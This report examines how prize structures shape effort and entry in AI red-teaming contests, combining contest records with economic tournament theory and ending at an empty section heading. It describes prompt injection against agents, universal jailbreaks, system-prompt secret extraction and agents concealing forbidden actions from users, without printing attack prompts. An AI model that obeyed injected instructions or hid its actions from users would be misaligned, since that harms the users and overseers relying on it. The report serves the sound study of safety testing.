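# How Prize Design Shapes Expert Effort in AI Red-Teaming Contests

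## What AI red-teaming contests are and how they pay

In an AI red-teaming contest, people from outside an AI company try to make an AI system break its own rules, usually for money. The company or other sponsor hopes to learn of the system's weaknesses before someone hostile does.

The organisers of the first big public red-teaming event defined red teaming as "intentionally seeking to break safety barriers on a technology" to understand what the technology can do, where its limits lie and how to improve it (summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2024). Much of this work happens privately inside AI companies, but a contest opens it to outsiders. The sponsor, usually an AI developer or a government institute, funds the contest and wants its findings.

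Benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed list of test questions, cost less to run than red-teaming. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that people attacking real models give a better idea of how defences will hold up, because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to the target. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) also points out that red teams attack the whole product, while many safety benchmarks test only the model inside it.

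### What counts as a break, and who decides

A break is an attack that, according to the contest's judges, made the AI system violate a stated rule. Entrants often call a break a jailbreak when it bypasses a model's safeguards. Many recent contests concern AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, for example by sending email or editing code. The typical attack in these contests is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker tries to redirect the agent by hiding instructions in material it reads during a task.

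The cheapest way to judge entries is with a computer program. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, an academic conference on machine-learning security. Success meant recovering a secret string from a chatbot's instructions, which was easy to check because an entrant either had the string or did not. Few real harms are so easy to check, and contests on agents often add an AI judge. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such contest. For most scenarios, a program confirmed that the agent had taken the forbidden action, and an AI judge then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack from the user. An attack counted as a break only if it scored above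 7 on every criterion. The organisers based that pass mark on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data, so the number of breaks depends partly on their judgement.

AI judges make mistakes, so some sponsors have people review disputed rulings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in spring 2025, in which an AI system gave a quick first ruling and government experts heard appeals. Other organisers use human judges from the start. Under the rules of GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, two of three human judges must approve an attack.

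Human judging takes the most work when the entry is a written argument. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) compared reviewing each of the 200 reports they received at one event to a small peer review. They triaged (checked and sorted) the reports in layers, and gave a full review only to those that passed the quicker checks.

### Four ways of paying

Nearly every contest uses one of four payment forms, or a mixture of them.

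- A tournament pays by rank among entrants, whatever the absolute level of performance. GSMA ranks people by the number of challenges they complete and settles ties by success rate.
- Payment per break gives money for each accepted attack. Yanni, in *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI*, announced a $30,000 pool from which every successful jailbreak would earn something.
- A bounty is a posted payment for meeting a fixed standard, such as the first valid report of a flaw. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reported a top reward of nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws.
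- A prize for a judged report goes to the best written case that a system is faulty. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* is a winner's account of one, earned by documenting that a model gave false legal advice.

These forms place the risk on different people. A tournament sponsor knows the total payout in advance but not what it will buy. With a bounty, the sponsor knows what each payment buys but can't know how many claims will come in, if any. A tournament entrant can do excellent work and earn nothing because a few others did better, which cannot happen under a flat rate per break. A fixed pool shared among all breaks falls between the two. If each entrant's share of the pool matches their share of the total output (a proportional prize), every new break makes the existing ones worth a little less.

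Tournaments also differ in how they split the money. Winner-take-all tournaments give the whole prize to the top entrant. Tournaments with graduated prizes pay several ranks, with less for each lower one. The prize gap is the difference in money between one rank and the next.

HackAPrompt 2.0 combined several kinds of prize. Besides the shared pool, it offered $500 to whoever held the shortest working prompt for a given task, and the money passed to anyone who submitted a shorter one. It offered another $30,000 for the most unusual, funniest and strangest attacks.

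### From one weekend in Las Vegas to a regular calendar

Public contests reached a large scale in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers over two and a half days. Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 challenges as they could. Some challenges were worth 20 points and others 50; KQED listed bias against a particular group of people among the 50-point ones. Human judges reviewed successful submissions and awarded the points. The top three scored 510, 440 and 360, and each won a graphics card worth about $4,500, so the only difference in prizes was between third place and fourth.

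Those three cards were worth about $6 per participant, so the prizes can hardly explain why about 2,500 people queued on the opening day. The format also left little room for hard work on any one task, so the sponsors got a small effort from each of many people. Fifty minutes across 21 challenges is less than two and a half minutes per challenge, and the average conversation was 9.4 messages long, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*.

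HackAPrompt 1.0, an online contest held the same year, paid cash and had no 50-minute time limit. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, report that more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts (the text that a user types to a model) against three models. Each of the ten challenges was to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key, so a program could check every entry. Prizes totalled $37,500 and were awarded mostly by rank. The top five places earned $5,000, $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $500 in cash, plus sponsors' credits. A separate $2,000 went to the best entry against FlanT5-XXL, the least well-known of the three models.

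The scoring rule was explicit. For each challenge that an entrant beat,

score = difficulty × (constant − length of the prompt),

and the score doubled if the target was ChatGPT. Difficulty ran from 1 to 10, and length was in tokens, the word fragments that models process. In the organisers' worked example, a 500-token prompt that beats ChatGPT on a challenge of difficulty 3 earns 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000 points.

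Entrants seem to have followed the incentives closely. The organisers expected GPT-3 to be the favourite target because it was well known, had weaker defences than ChatGPT and was the default choice on the practice page. It drew only about 56,000 of some 560,000 prompts, against 277,000 for ChatGPT and 228,000 for FlanT5-XXL. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to the double score and the special prize. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because some entrants also found FlanT5-XXL easier to fool and nobody ran the same contest without the bonuses. Prompts also grew shorter as the deadline approached, which is consistent with the penalty on length.

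Since then, one-off events have given way to series. Gray Swan opened a permanent online arena in September 2024. In 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 for reports on its open model gpt-oss-20b, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection ran six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection AI. Dziemian and colleagues explain that the contest is repeated, with new scenarios and the latest models each round, because a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date. Mitchell (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches AI security challenge with AWS*, reported a $100,000 contest from other sponsors in August 2026, and in October Gray Swan launched its largest contest yet, with $300,000 from four AI developers.

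### What the sponsor wants to buy

A developer about to release a model may care only about its worst flaw. The clearest example is a universal jailbreak, one attack method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden requests. Finding one is likely to take long, concentrated work by a few very good people, and many small breaks are no substitute. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a contest that produced something close to a universal jailbreak. One entrant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

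A contest can instead aim for coverage, meaning a full view of the ways a system can do harm. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) takes this to be the main objective of red teaming. Coverage calls for many people with different professions, languages and ways of thinking, each trying something the others have not. In Singapore's 2026 challenge, getting a model to reveal protected information took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, while a single plain question in Khmer did it at once (IMDA, *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations*, 2026). More persistence in English would not have uncovered the weakness in Khmer. A sponsor who wants coverage has little use for the tenth report of the same flaw, but a flat payment per break rewards it as much as the first.

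A fair comparison of models requires entrants to spread their effort evenly, but they have no reason of their own to do so. Models are usually compared by attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a break, which means little if the best attackers all chose the same target. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and randomised which one each person saw first. Most models then drew a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160, but the number of attempts still varied. The model with the highest success rate received 19,600 attempts and the one with the lowest received 12,000. HackAPrompt's double score for ChatGPT is a sensible way to get people to try the harder target, but it would be a poor idea in a contest meant to compare models.

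Some sponsors mainly want data to train models or build later tests. They value failed attempts too, and need both volume and variety. The SaTML contest, which was designed to collect a dataset, recorded 137,063 conversations, 4% of which revealed the secret. The organisers counted only 30% of the opening messages as distinct. Many teams evidently repeated one attack with small changes, which is reasonable for a team trying to win but adds less to the dataset than one would expect from the number of conversations.

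The last aim is recruitment. In one open online qualifier, held with the US standards agency NIST, 457 people enrolled, and the organisers picked the team for a later in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. Gray Swan now offers its top performers a way into paid testing work for clients (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A sponsor who is hiring needs tasks hard enough to distinguish very good testers from good ones, but doesn't need to learn anything new about the model.

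Contests run into trouble when they pay for something other than what the sponsor wants. At DEF CON 2024, McGregor and colleagues wanted evidence of systematic flaws in a language model, but most of the 495 participants submitted single examples of bad behaviour. To keep people interested, the judges introduced a $50 payment for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then submitted large numbers of jailbreaks that were easy to mass-produce, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. The small payments do seem to have helped one security engineer, who relied on them early on and later won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. The judges believe he would have given up without the early money.

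### Measuring expert effort

Effort here means the hours an entrant spends, the number of attempts they make, the difficulty of the target they choose, and the novelty of what they try. Researchers can try to measure all four, but contest records document some of them well and others hardly at all.

Attempts are the easiest measure of effort to count. Schulhoff and colleagues used the number of prompts, but acknowledged that this missed people who worked elsewhere. The count also depends on what qualifies as an attempt. In the contest of Dziemian and colleagues, entrants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. They held about 272,000 chats, submitted 67,600 and scored 8,648 breaks, a success rate of 3% per chat or 13% per submission. Scoring rules can distort the count too. SaTML ranked attackers by how many secrets they extracted and how few scored attempts they used,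 so a careful team would do most of its work in the unscored practice stage.

Hours spent are much harder to measure, because platforms log when things happen but not how long anyone was thinking. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, studied a ten-day contest run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box, and timed each team's first success in two ways. The median was 13.6 hours from the opening of the contest, but about 19 minutes from when a team first launched a challenge. The first figure mostly reflects time zones and day jobs, and even the second leaves out any preparation away from the platform.

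It is easy to observe which targets teams choose. In the same contest, 170 of 217 active teams attempted the final and hardest challenge, and 74 solved it. Every team that solved ten or more challenges attempted it, compared with about half of the other teams. Researchers can assess novelty only afterwards, by grouping attacks with similar wording, and such methods can mistake a reworded old idea for a new one.

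None of these records measures expertise separately from results. A high score may come from skill, long hours or a weak target, and the logs rarely show which. They are worst at recording failed effort. Bozdemir and colleagues counted people as active only if they succeeded at least once, so their count of 287 inactive registrants would not separate someone who tried for ten days and failed from someone who never logged in.

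## How competing for a prize produces effort, and when strong rivals reduce it

Records from red-teaming contests measure effort poorly, so the best evidence on how prizes affect it comes from economic theory and from contests in other fields, mainly programming and sport. A direct test would randomly vary the number or strength of each person's rivals, which red-teaming organisers rarely, if ever, do.

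### Two equal entrants

The standard model of a tournament comes from Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. They wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. They argued that the president's salary is a prize, and that the firm recovers its cost because the prize makes people in more junior positions work harder.

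In the simplest version, entrants A and B compete, and each one's result is effort plus luck. The winner receives W₁ and the loser W₂. If A puts in effort a and B puts in effort b, A wins whenever B's advantage in luck is smaller than a − b. A little more work by A matters only if the two results would otherwise have been almost tied. The chance of that is g(a − b), where g is the probability density of the difference in luck. One more unit of effort is therefore worth (W₁ − W₂) × g(a − b) to A, who keeps working until the next unit costs more than that. Two identical entrants choose the same effort, so a − b is zero and

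marginal cost of effort = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

In the formula, the prizes affect effort only through the prize gap. Giving both entrants another $1,000 would make the contest more attractive to enter, but it wouldn't make either of them work harder.

Suppose the winner gets $4,000 more than the loser, and that h hours of work cost an entrant h² dollars, so each hour costs more than the one before. Each entrant's luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation equivalent to 20 hours of work. The difference between the two entrants' luck then has a density at zero of 1/(2 × 20 × √π), or about 0.0141. Each entrant works until the marginal cost of an hour, 2h dollars, equals the expected gain from it, 4,000 × 0.0141 dollars, so h is about 28 hours. That work costs each entrant about $800, for an even chance of the extra $4,000.

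If the standard deviation of luck doubles to 40 hours, an additional hour is half as likely to decide the result, and effort halves to 14 hours. The sponsor would have to double the prize gap to bring effort back to 28 hours. In a red-teaming contest, inconsistent judging is one source of luck, so sponsors may be able to increase effort by improving the judging as well as by raising the prize.

The formula fails when there is too little luck. With a standard deviation of 10 hours, each entrant would work 56 hours, at a cost of almost $3,200, for an even chance of gaining $4,000. Either would do better to make no effort. But if one gives up, the other can win with very little work, which tempts the first to come back. Lazear and Rosen point out that such a contest has no stable outcome in which each entrant settles on a fixed amount of effort.

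Lazear and Rosen also showed that, if people don't mind risk, a sponsor can get the same effort without a tournament. The sponsor can pay a rate for each unit of output, which resembles payment per break, or a fixed sum to anyone who beats a set standard, which resembles a bounty. The best choice often depends on the cost of measurement. They argue that tournaments make sense where ranking people costs less than measuring what each has produced. That fits judged reports quite well, since a judge can often tell which of two reports is better without being able to put a dollar value on either.

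### More rivals, less effort each

A second model is more convenient for contests with many entrants. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a person's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total spending, where spending includes the value of their time. If one entrant spends x, the others together spend X, and the prize is V, that entrant's expected profit is

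V × x/(x + X) − x.

Another dollar of spending raises the expected prize by V × X/(x + X)², and the entrant stops when this falls to one dollar. With n equal entrants, X is (n − 1)x. Each then spends (n − 1)V/n², and all of them together spend (n − 1)V/n. For a $10,000 prize, this gives:

| Entrants | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
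| 3 | $2,222 | $6,667 | $1,111 |
| 5 | $1,600 | $8,000 | $400 |
| 10 | $900 | $9,000 | $100 |
| 100 | $99 | $9,900 | $1 |

Going from two entrants to ten cuts individual effort by 64% but raises total effort by 80%. Expected profit falls even faster than individual effort, so even a modest entry cost would keep many people out of a crowded contest. These results also hold for a proportional prize, where entrants receive a share of the pool instead of a chance to win all of it.

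### Why a sponsor may still want a crowd

Because individual effort falls as more people enter, several economists recommended small contests, sometimes with only two entrants. Terwiesch and Xu (2008) argued in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* that this advice overlooks what many sponsors want. A sales manager wants everyone to sell more, but a research department would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones. A larger crowd gives it more chances of getting the outstanding idea.

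How much this helps depends on the problem. The clearest case is what they call a trial-and-error project, where nobody can tell how well an idea will work before trying it. Every trial is a random draw, and each entrant submits their best result. Someone who makes 10 of the 100 trials in a contest has a one-in-ten chance of having the best result. The chance of winning therefore equals the entrant's share of trials, so the Tullock formula applies.

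If each trial costs $10 and the prize is $10,000, two entrants make 250 trials each, or 500 in all. Ten entrants make only 90 each, but 900 in all, which is better for the sponsor, who doesn't care who made the trials. Adding entrants beyond that helps much less. A hundred entrants would make 990 trials in all, only 10% more than ten entrants, and in this model the quality of the best result rises only with the logarithm of the number of trials. The sponsor would also have to check entries from ten times as many people, which the model leaves out.

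Terwiesch and Xu found that open entry is also best for what they call ideation projects, in which entrants can't predict the sponsor's taste and every submission is another chance to match it. When results depend mainly on expertise, having more entrants helps if skill varies enough, because a larger group is likely to include a better expert. These results assume that the sponsor cares only about the best submission. If the sponsor cares only about the average submission, open entry is the wrong choice in all three cases.

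In their analysis of expertise, they had argued that every entrant works less as rivals are added. Körpeoğlu and Cho corrected this claim in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, showing that some highly skilled entrants may work harder because a larger field is likely to contain a better rival they have to beat.

A crowd also wastes work, since the sponsor has no use for most of the losing entries. Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011) put a limit on that waste in *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*. In their model, entrants differ in skill, quality is skill multiplied by effort, and the highest-quality entry wins. On average, the best entry accounts for at least half of the total quality, however many people enter. The limit depends on skilled people choosing to do more, so it doesn't apply to the Tullock contest between equals, where each of ten entrants does a tenth of the work.

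### Evidence from 9,661 programming contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested these ideas on data from TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve set problems. Entrants had 75 minutes for three problems, and software scored their solutions for correctness and speed. TopCoder divided the several hundred entrants at each event into virtual rooms of at most 20, and they competed mainly against others in the same room.

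Room sizes varied for reasons that had little to do with the contest. The number of entrants was rarely a multiple of 20, and some people registered but didn't turn up. The researchers could therefore compare rooms that worked on the same problem but had different numbers of competitors, after adjusting for differences in skill. They had 9,661 observations, each covering one room and one problem.

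Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical level of 283. The top score fell by only 0.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from no change. This is roughly what we would expect if each added competitor made people try less hard but also gave the room another chance at an excellent solution.

The effect of adding competitors on the top score depended on the kind of problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single field, such as simple mathematics, and had a fairly standard solution method. One asked how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Other problems combined several fields. One about basketball strategy drew on geometry, graph theory and mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it produced a working solution.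 Each additional competitor lowered the top score by about 5.5 points on single-field problems but raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined fields. The average score fell on both kinds of problem, though by much less on those that combined fields.

The main weakness of this evidence is its narrow range. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the results are little guide to what happens when a contest grows from two entrants to ten, or from 20 to 2,000. Because of the time limit, entrants could vary their effort only by concentrating more or less, since they could not work for another weekend. Money also may not have been the main motive, since the researchers found the same fall in average scores in contests that paid no cash, where people competed only for rank and public rating.

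### Who slows down and who speeds up

Individuals differ widely around this average. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 programmers in 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes. TopCoder assigned the programmers to rooms at random, and their earlier contest results gave a good measure of skill.

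When the number of competitors rose from 17 to 19, the least skilled scored about the same, those of middling skill scored worse, and roughly the top 5% scored better. The proposed explanation is that the weakest entrants had almost no chance of a prize anyway, so more rivals made little difference to them. Entrants in the middle faced more rivals of similar ability, so the prize no longer seemed worth the effort. The best entrants could usually win without full effort, but a larger field gave them more reason to try harder.

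The researchers then fitted a model to the data and used it to simulate rooms of other sizes. In the simulation, increasing the number of competitors from 14 to 25 lowered the mean score by 41 points and raised the maximum by 386. The increase in the maximum deserves some caution because no room in the data had fewer than 15 people or more than 20, and the prediction for the best programmers depends heavily on what the model assumes about their costs. The 2011 study of the same platform found no significant change in the top score overall.

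### One much stronger rival

Adding a rival of unknown ability is different from adding one whom everybody expects to win. The Lazear and Rosen model can show why the second may be worse for effort. Take the same two entrants and the same $4,000 gap, but let one of them have a head start in skill, measured in hours of work. The other would have to work that many more hours just to draw level. The hours that each of them chooses to work are then:

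| Head start of the stronger entrant | Luck with a standard deviation of 20 hours | Luck with a standard deviation of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 14 |
| 30 hours | 16 | 12 |
| 60 hours | 3 | 8 |

Both entrants cut back by the same amount. With a head start of 60 hours and the smaller amount of luck, the stronger one wins 98% of the time, so neither can change the outcome much by working harder. Luck reduces effort between equals, but the bottom row shows that it increases effort between very unequal entrants, because it gives the weaker one a better chance of winning and so gives both more reason to work.

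Both sides cut their effort equally only in this simple version. *Player strength and effort in contests* (Giebe and Gürtler, 2024) finds that in contests with three or more unequal entrants, the stronger ones may work more or less than the weaker ones, depending on how each person's performance varies.

The best-known evidence comes from golf. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who was then by far the best player. When Woods played, the others scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament. The difference varied with how well Woods was playing. *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) reports Brown's estimate that Woods earned nearly $6 million more between 1999 and 2006 because other golfers made less effort.

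Other researchers have disputed the result. *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) summarises the main objections, which Connolly and Rendleman raised in 2014. The effect did not hold up when they changed the sample or added missing tournaments. It also did not hold up when they allowed for conditions that affect everyone at a tournament, such as bad weather, although Brown had reported similar findings with the data grouped in other ways. An earlier study by Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo found that golfers who played in the same group as Woods did no worse than others.

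Babington and colleagues then ran their own tests on men's and women's golf and alpine skiing, all four of which had an obvious star. Their estimates for men's golf were close to Brown's but too imprecise to rule out no effect. They found no reliable effect in the other three settings either, though in women's skiing there were weak signs that lower-ranked racers did better against the star.

The golf result is therefore a poor basis for designing a contest. Even at face value, 0.8 strokes is about 0.3% of a typical four-round score. But one would expect a small effect in professional golf. Golfers who have travelled to a tournament will probably play it properly, and since many places earn money, a golfer with no hope of beating Woods can still play for second. Someone testing a chatbot at home in the evenings can more easily give up. The effect could be larger in a red-teaming contest with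 one dominant entrant and a single prize, but the sports data can't show whether it would be.

Handicaps and divisions can limit the problem. Lazear and Rosen show that handicaps can restore the incentive to work when the sponsor knows people's abilities in advance. TopCoder has stronger and weaker programmers compete in separate divisions. In simulations by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, splitting the upper division into smaller ones raised scores near the top of each new division, where people now had a better chance of winning, but lowered scores near the bottom, where people no longer had weaker rivals close behind. Splitting it into four raised the predicted score of the very best programmers by about 1,500 points and that of the best in the lowest group by 268. A red-teaming platform that runs regular contests would have the past results needed to set handicaps or divisions, but the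 organiser of a one-off event usually would not.

### Competition and original ideas

Rivals can also affect what people try. In *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2020) studied online contests to design company logos, in which the sponsor rates designs while the contest is still running. Gross used image-comparison software to measure how closely each new design resembled the same designer's earlier ones.

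Designers who had received a top rating and faced no strong rival tended to submit small variations on the successful design. They were more likely to try something new if a rival had also received a top rating, since a small variation might no longer be enough to win. Designers who faced many strong rivals tended to stop submitting.

Repetition is also a problem for red-teaming sponsors, as in the SaTML contest. Gross's results suggest a few well-matched rivals might lead a successful attacker to look for a second idea, but those results come from logo contests. A logo contest has one winner, so a designer gains nothing from submitting the same good logo twice. If a red-teaming contest pays for every break, an attacker can earn more by repeating what works, and strong rivals may do little to change that.

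### What a public leaderboard does

A leaderboard shows entrants during the contest how far ahead or behind they are, which can raise or lower their effort. People in a close race have a reason to keep going, while those who see they are far behind may give up, and a leader far ahead may relax.

In the two-entrant example, a leaderboard moves effort from lopsided contests to close ones without changing the average. Suppose that luck has a standard deviation of 20 hours, and that the entrants are equally likely to be well matched or separated by a 60-hour head start. If a leaderboard shows them which, each works 28 hours when they are well matched and 3 when they are not, an average of about 16. If neither can find out, each works about 16 hours in both cases. The averages match because the example assumes that costs rise with the square of hours. Other assumptions would make the leaderboard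 raise or lower average effort, so theory alone can't settle whether leaderboards help.

Lemus and Marshall (2021) studied this question in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, using data from Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. Entrants can submit many times, and a public leaderboard shows their scores on part of the test data. The final ranking depends on another part that they never see, so the leaderboard is a useful but imperfect guide to who is winning. Lemus and Marshall fitted a model of entrants' decisions to the Kaggle records and used it to simulate the same contests without a leaderboard. They concluded that the leaderboard improved results on average, which means that its encouragement of some entrants outweighed its discouragement of others.

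TopCoder entrants can see who else is in the room, with names coloured by skill rating, who has submitted solutions, and the provisional scores of those solutions. The TopCoder studies did not test the effect of displaying this information.

Kaggle is an encouraging precedent for red-teaming, but there are two reasons to doubt that it applies. A Kaggle score can nearly always improve a little, so someone in fortieth place can make visible progress, whereas an attacker who has not yet managed a break may spend days at zero. Unlike a Kaggle leaderboard, a red-teaming leaderboard also reveals whether a target can be broken at all. The first success against a difficult model shows other contestants that a break is possible, which could encourage them even though they have fallen behind. If the board stays empty for a week, they may reasonably decide to spend their time elsewhere.

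### How well the comparison fits red-teaming

The trial-and-error model describes much of red-teaming well. Attackers usually can't tell whether an idea will work until they try it, trying it takes little effort, and they can discard the failures. Difficult targets also resemble TopCoder's combined problems more than its standard ones, since no textbook method exists and an unexpected approach may succeed. This is a fairly good argument for admitting many contestants when a sponsor wants to find a model's single worst flaw.

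The comparison is weaker where attackers learn. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, entrants learn nothing from one trial that helps with the next. Red-teamers learn constantly, and a method that works once may work in many places, as one entrant's family of attacks did in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Someone who finds such a method early can get far ahead of the others. Even if the entrants started out nearly equal, the contest may then resemble the bottom row of the head-start table, and most of them may have little reason to continue.

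It is weaker again when the sponsor wants coverage. The Tullock formula adds up everyone's effort, and Terwiesch and Xu look at the best entry or the average one. None of these measures shows how many different flaws were found. Ten entrants who spend $900 each may all find the same weakness, in which case the sponsor has paid for $9,000 of work and learned of only one flaw.

Many breaks also either succeed or fail, with no prize for coming close. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models this kind of problem, with software vulnerabilities as one example. The sponsor wants the highest possible chance that somebody finds the flaw, and each person decides only whether to search. If 20 people search and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. With 40 people, it is 98.5%. But inviting more people can lower the chance of success,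 because each expects more competition for the prize and fewer of them search. Even an unlimited crowd may fail unless it includes some people who give up nothing by searching, or who enjoy it for its own sake. Red-teaming may attract such people, judging by the queues at DEF CON in 2023.

There is little direct evidence that strong rivals discourage red-teamers. In the contest studied by Bozdemir and colleagues, weaker teams were much less likely to attempt the hardest challenge, perhaps because they saw no chance of catching up. They may just as well have run out of time or struggled with the earlier challenges. Separating these explanations would require something like TopCoder's random assignment. Teams of similar skill would work on the same targets, but some would face stronger rivals than others.

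## Who finds it worth entering

People decide whether to enter a contest before they decide how hard to work in it. That first decision depends largely on their entry cost, which is everything they must give up before they have any chance of a prize. For someone looking for software flaws, *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) counts the time needed to read the new code, write a program and build a test environment for attacks, plus whatever the person could have earned elsewhere. The entry threshold is the highest entry cost at which a person still finds it worth taking part.

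### The decision to search

In *Crowdsearch*, the model by Gersbach and colleagues in which even an unlimited crowd can miss a flaw, each person decides only whether to enter. A sponsor invites n people to look for one flaw and offers a single prize, V. Each person knows their own entry cost, c, but not anyone else's. They also know how costs are distributed across the group, with F(c) being the probability that a given person's cost is c or less. Everyone who enters incurs their cost and finds the flaw with probability q, independently of the others. If several people find it, a random draw decides who gets the prize.

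Everyone whose cost is below the entry threshold, t, searches, and everyone else stays out. The threshold satisfies

t = V × [1 − (1 − qF(t))ⁿ] / [nF(t)].

qF(t) is the probability that a given person searches and finds the flaw, so (1 − qF(t))ⁿ is the probability that nobody does. The top of the fraction is therefore the chance that somebody finds the flaw, and the bottom is the expected number of searchers. All searchers are equally likely to win, so dividing the top by the bottom gives each one's chance of winning. Someone whose cost is t expects to break even.

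In one of the paper's examples, converted here to dollars, the prize is $10,000, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and searchers' costs are spread evenly between $2,500 and $12,500.

| People invited | Entry threshold | Expected number who search | Chance that somebody finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3,780 | 1.3 | 48% |
| 100 | $2,767 | 2.7 | 74% |
| 1,000 | $2,531 | 3.1 | 79% |
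| No limit | $2,500 | 3.2 | 80% |

A person with no rivals would search at any cost below $5,000. With ten people invited, that threshold falls to $3,780, and in a very large crowd only people with costs close to $2,500 take part. The expected number of searchers levels off at about three because a fourth would push everyone's expected winnings below $2,500. Nobody coordinates who searches, so sometimes five people do and sometimes none do. If the sponsor could arrange for exactly three people to search, the chance of success would be 88%, higher than with any open crowd in this example.

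Rearranging the formula for very large crowds shows that the 80% ceiling depends only on the ratio of a lone searcher's expected prize, qV, to the lowest entry cost in the crowd. In the example, these are $5,000 and $2,500, so the ratio is 2.

| Lone searcher's expected prize ÷ lowest entry cost | Highest possible chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |
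| 4 | 98% |

Doubling the prize therefore raises the ceiling exactly as much as halving the lowest entry cost, from 80% to 98% in either case. If the flaw becomes half as easy to find, the sponsor has to double the prize to keep the ceiling at 80%.

Doubt about whether a flaw exists has the same effect as a smaller prize. Suppose the people in the example think there is only a 50% chance that the model has the flaw. A lone searcher then expects to win $2,500, no more than the lowest entry cost, so nobody has a reason to enter. A developer with a strong reputation for safety could run a contest, receive no reports, and wrongly take this as evidence that the model is secure.

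The ceiling disappears if entering costs some people nothing. When entry costs range from zero to $10,000, the chance of success is 78% with ten people and over 99% with 100. People who enjoy the work, or who want the reputation, can therefore be very valuable to a sponsor, even in small numbers.

### When inviting more people backfires

In a second example, costs cluster just below the value of the prize. The prize is again $10,000, anyone who searches is certain to find the flaw, and only about 12% of people have costs under $9,000. Inviting four people instead of two lowers the chance of success from 31.1% to 29.2%.

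Inviting four people instead of two lowers the cost threshold for searching from $9,151 to $8,828, a fall of less than 4%. But many of the people who were willing to search had costs between those two figures, so the chance that any given person searches drops from 17% to 8%. The chance of success also falls, and doesn't return to its two-person level until the sponsor has invited nine people.

This shouldn't worry most red-teaming sponsors. Under fairly mild assumptions, adding people always helps once the crowd is large enough. It also helps at every crowd size if the flaw is hard to find, because a rival who will probably fail barely reduces anyone else's chance of winning. In the second example, adding people helps at every crowd size whenever a searcher's chance of success is below about 9%.

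The chance of breaking a hard AI target is probably well below that. In a contest run by the company Stormrae, nearly 15,000 people sent 64,526 prompts to an AI system and broke it five times, so at most about one person in 3,000 succeeded. The fall in the second example is also small, at two percentage points. For a hard target, the ceiling is the bigger problem, since a low chance of success also lowers the expected prize.

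The model assumes that searchers succeed or fail independently, but real attackers often start with the same well-known tricks. When they do, a third searcher adds much less than the formula implies. The model also treats effort as all or nothing. That may be a fair approximation when most of the work is in getting set up, but it can't describe someone who tries for an evening and gives up. However, the paper shows that the model extends to many flaws of different kinds, each with its own prize and difficulty, which is closer to what most contests look for.

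### Restricting entry to a few finalists

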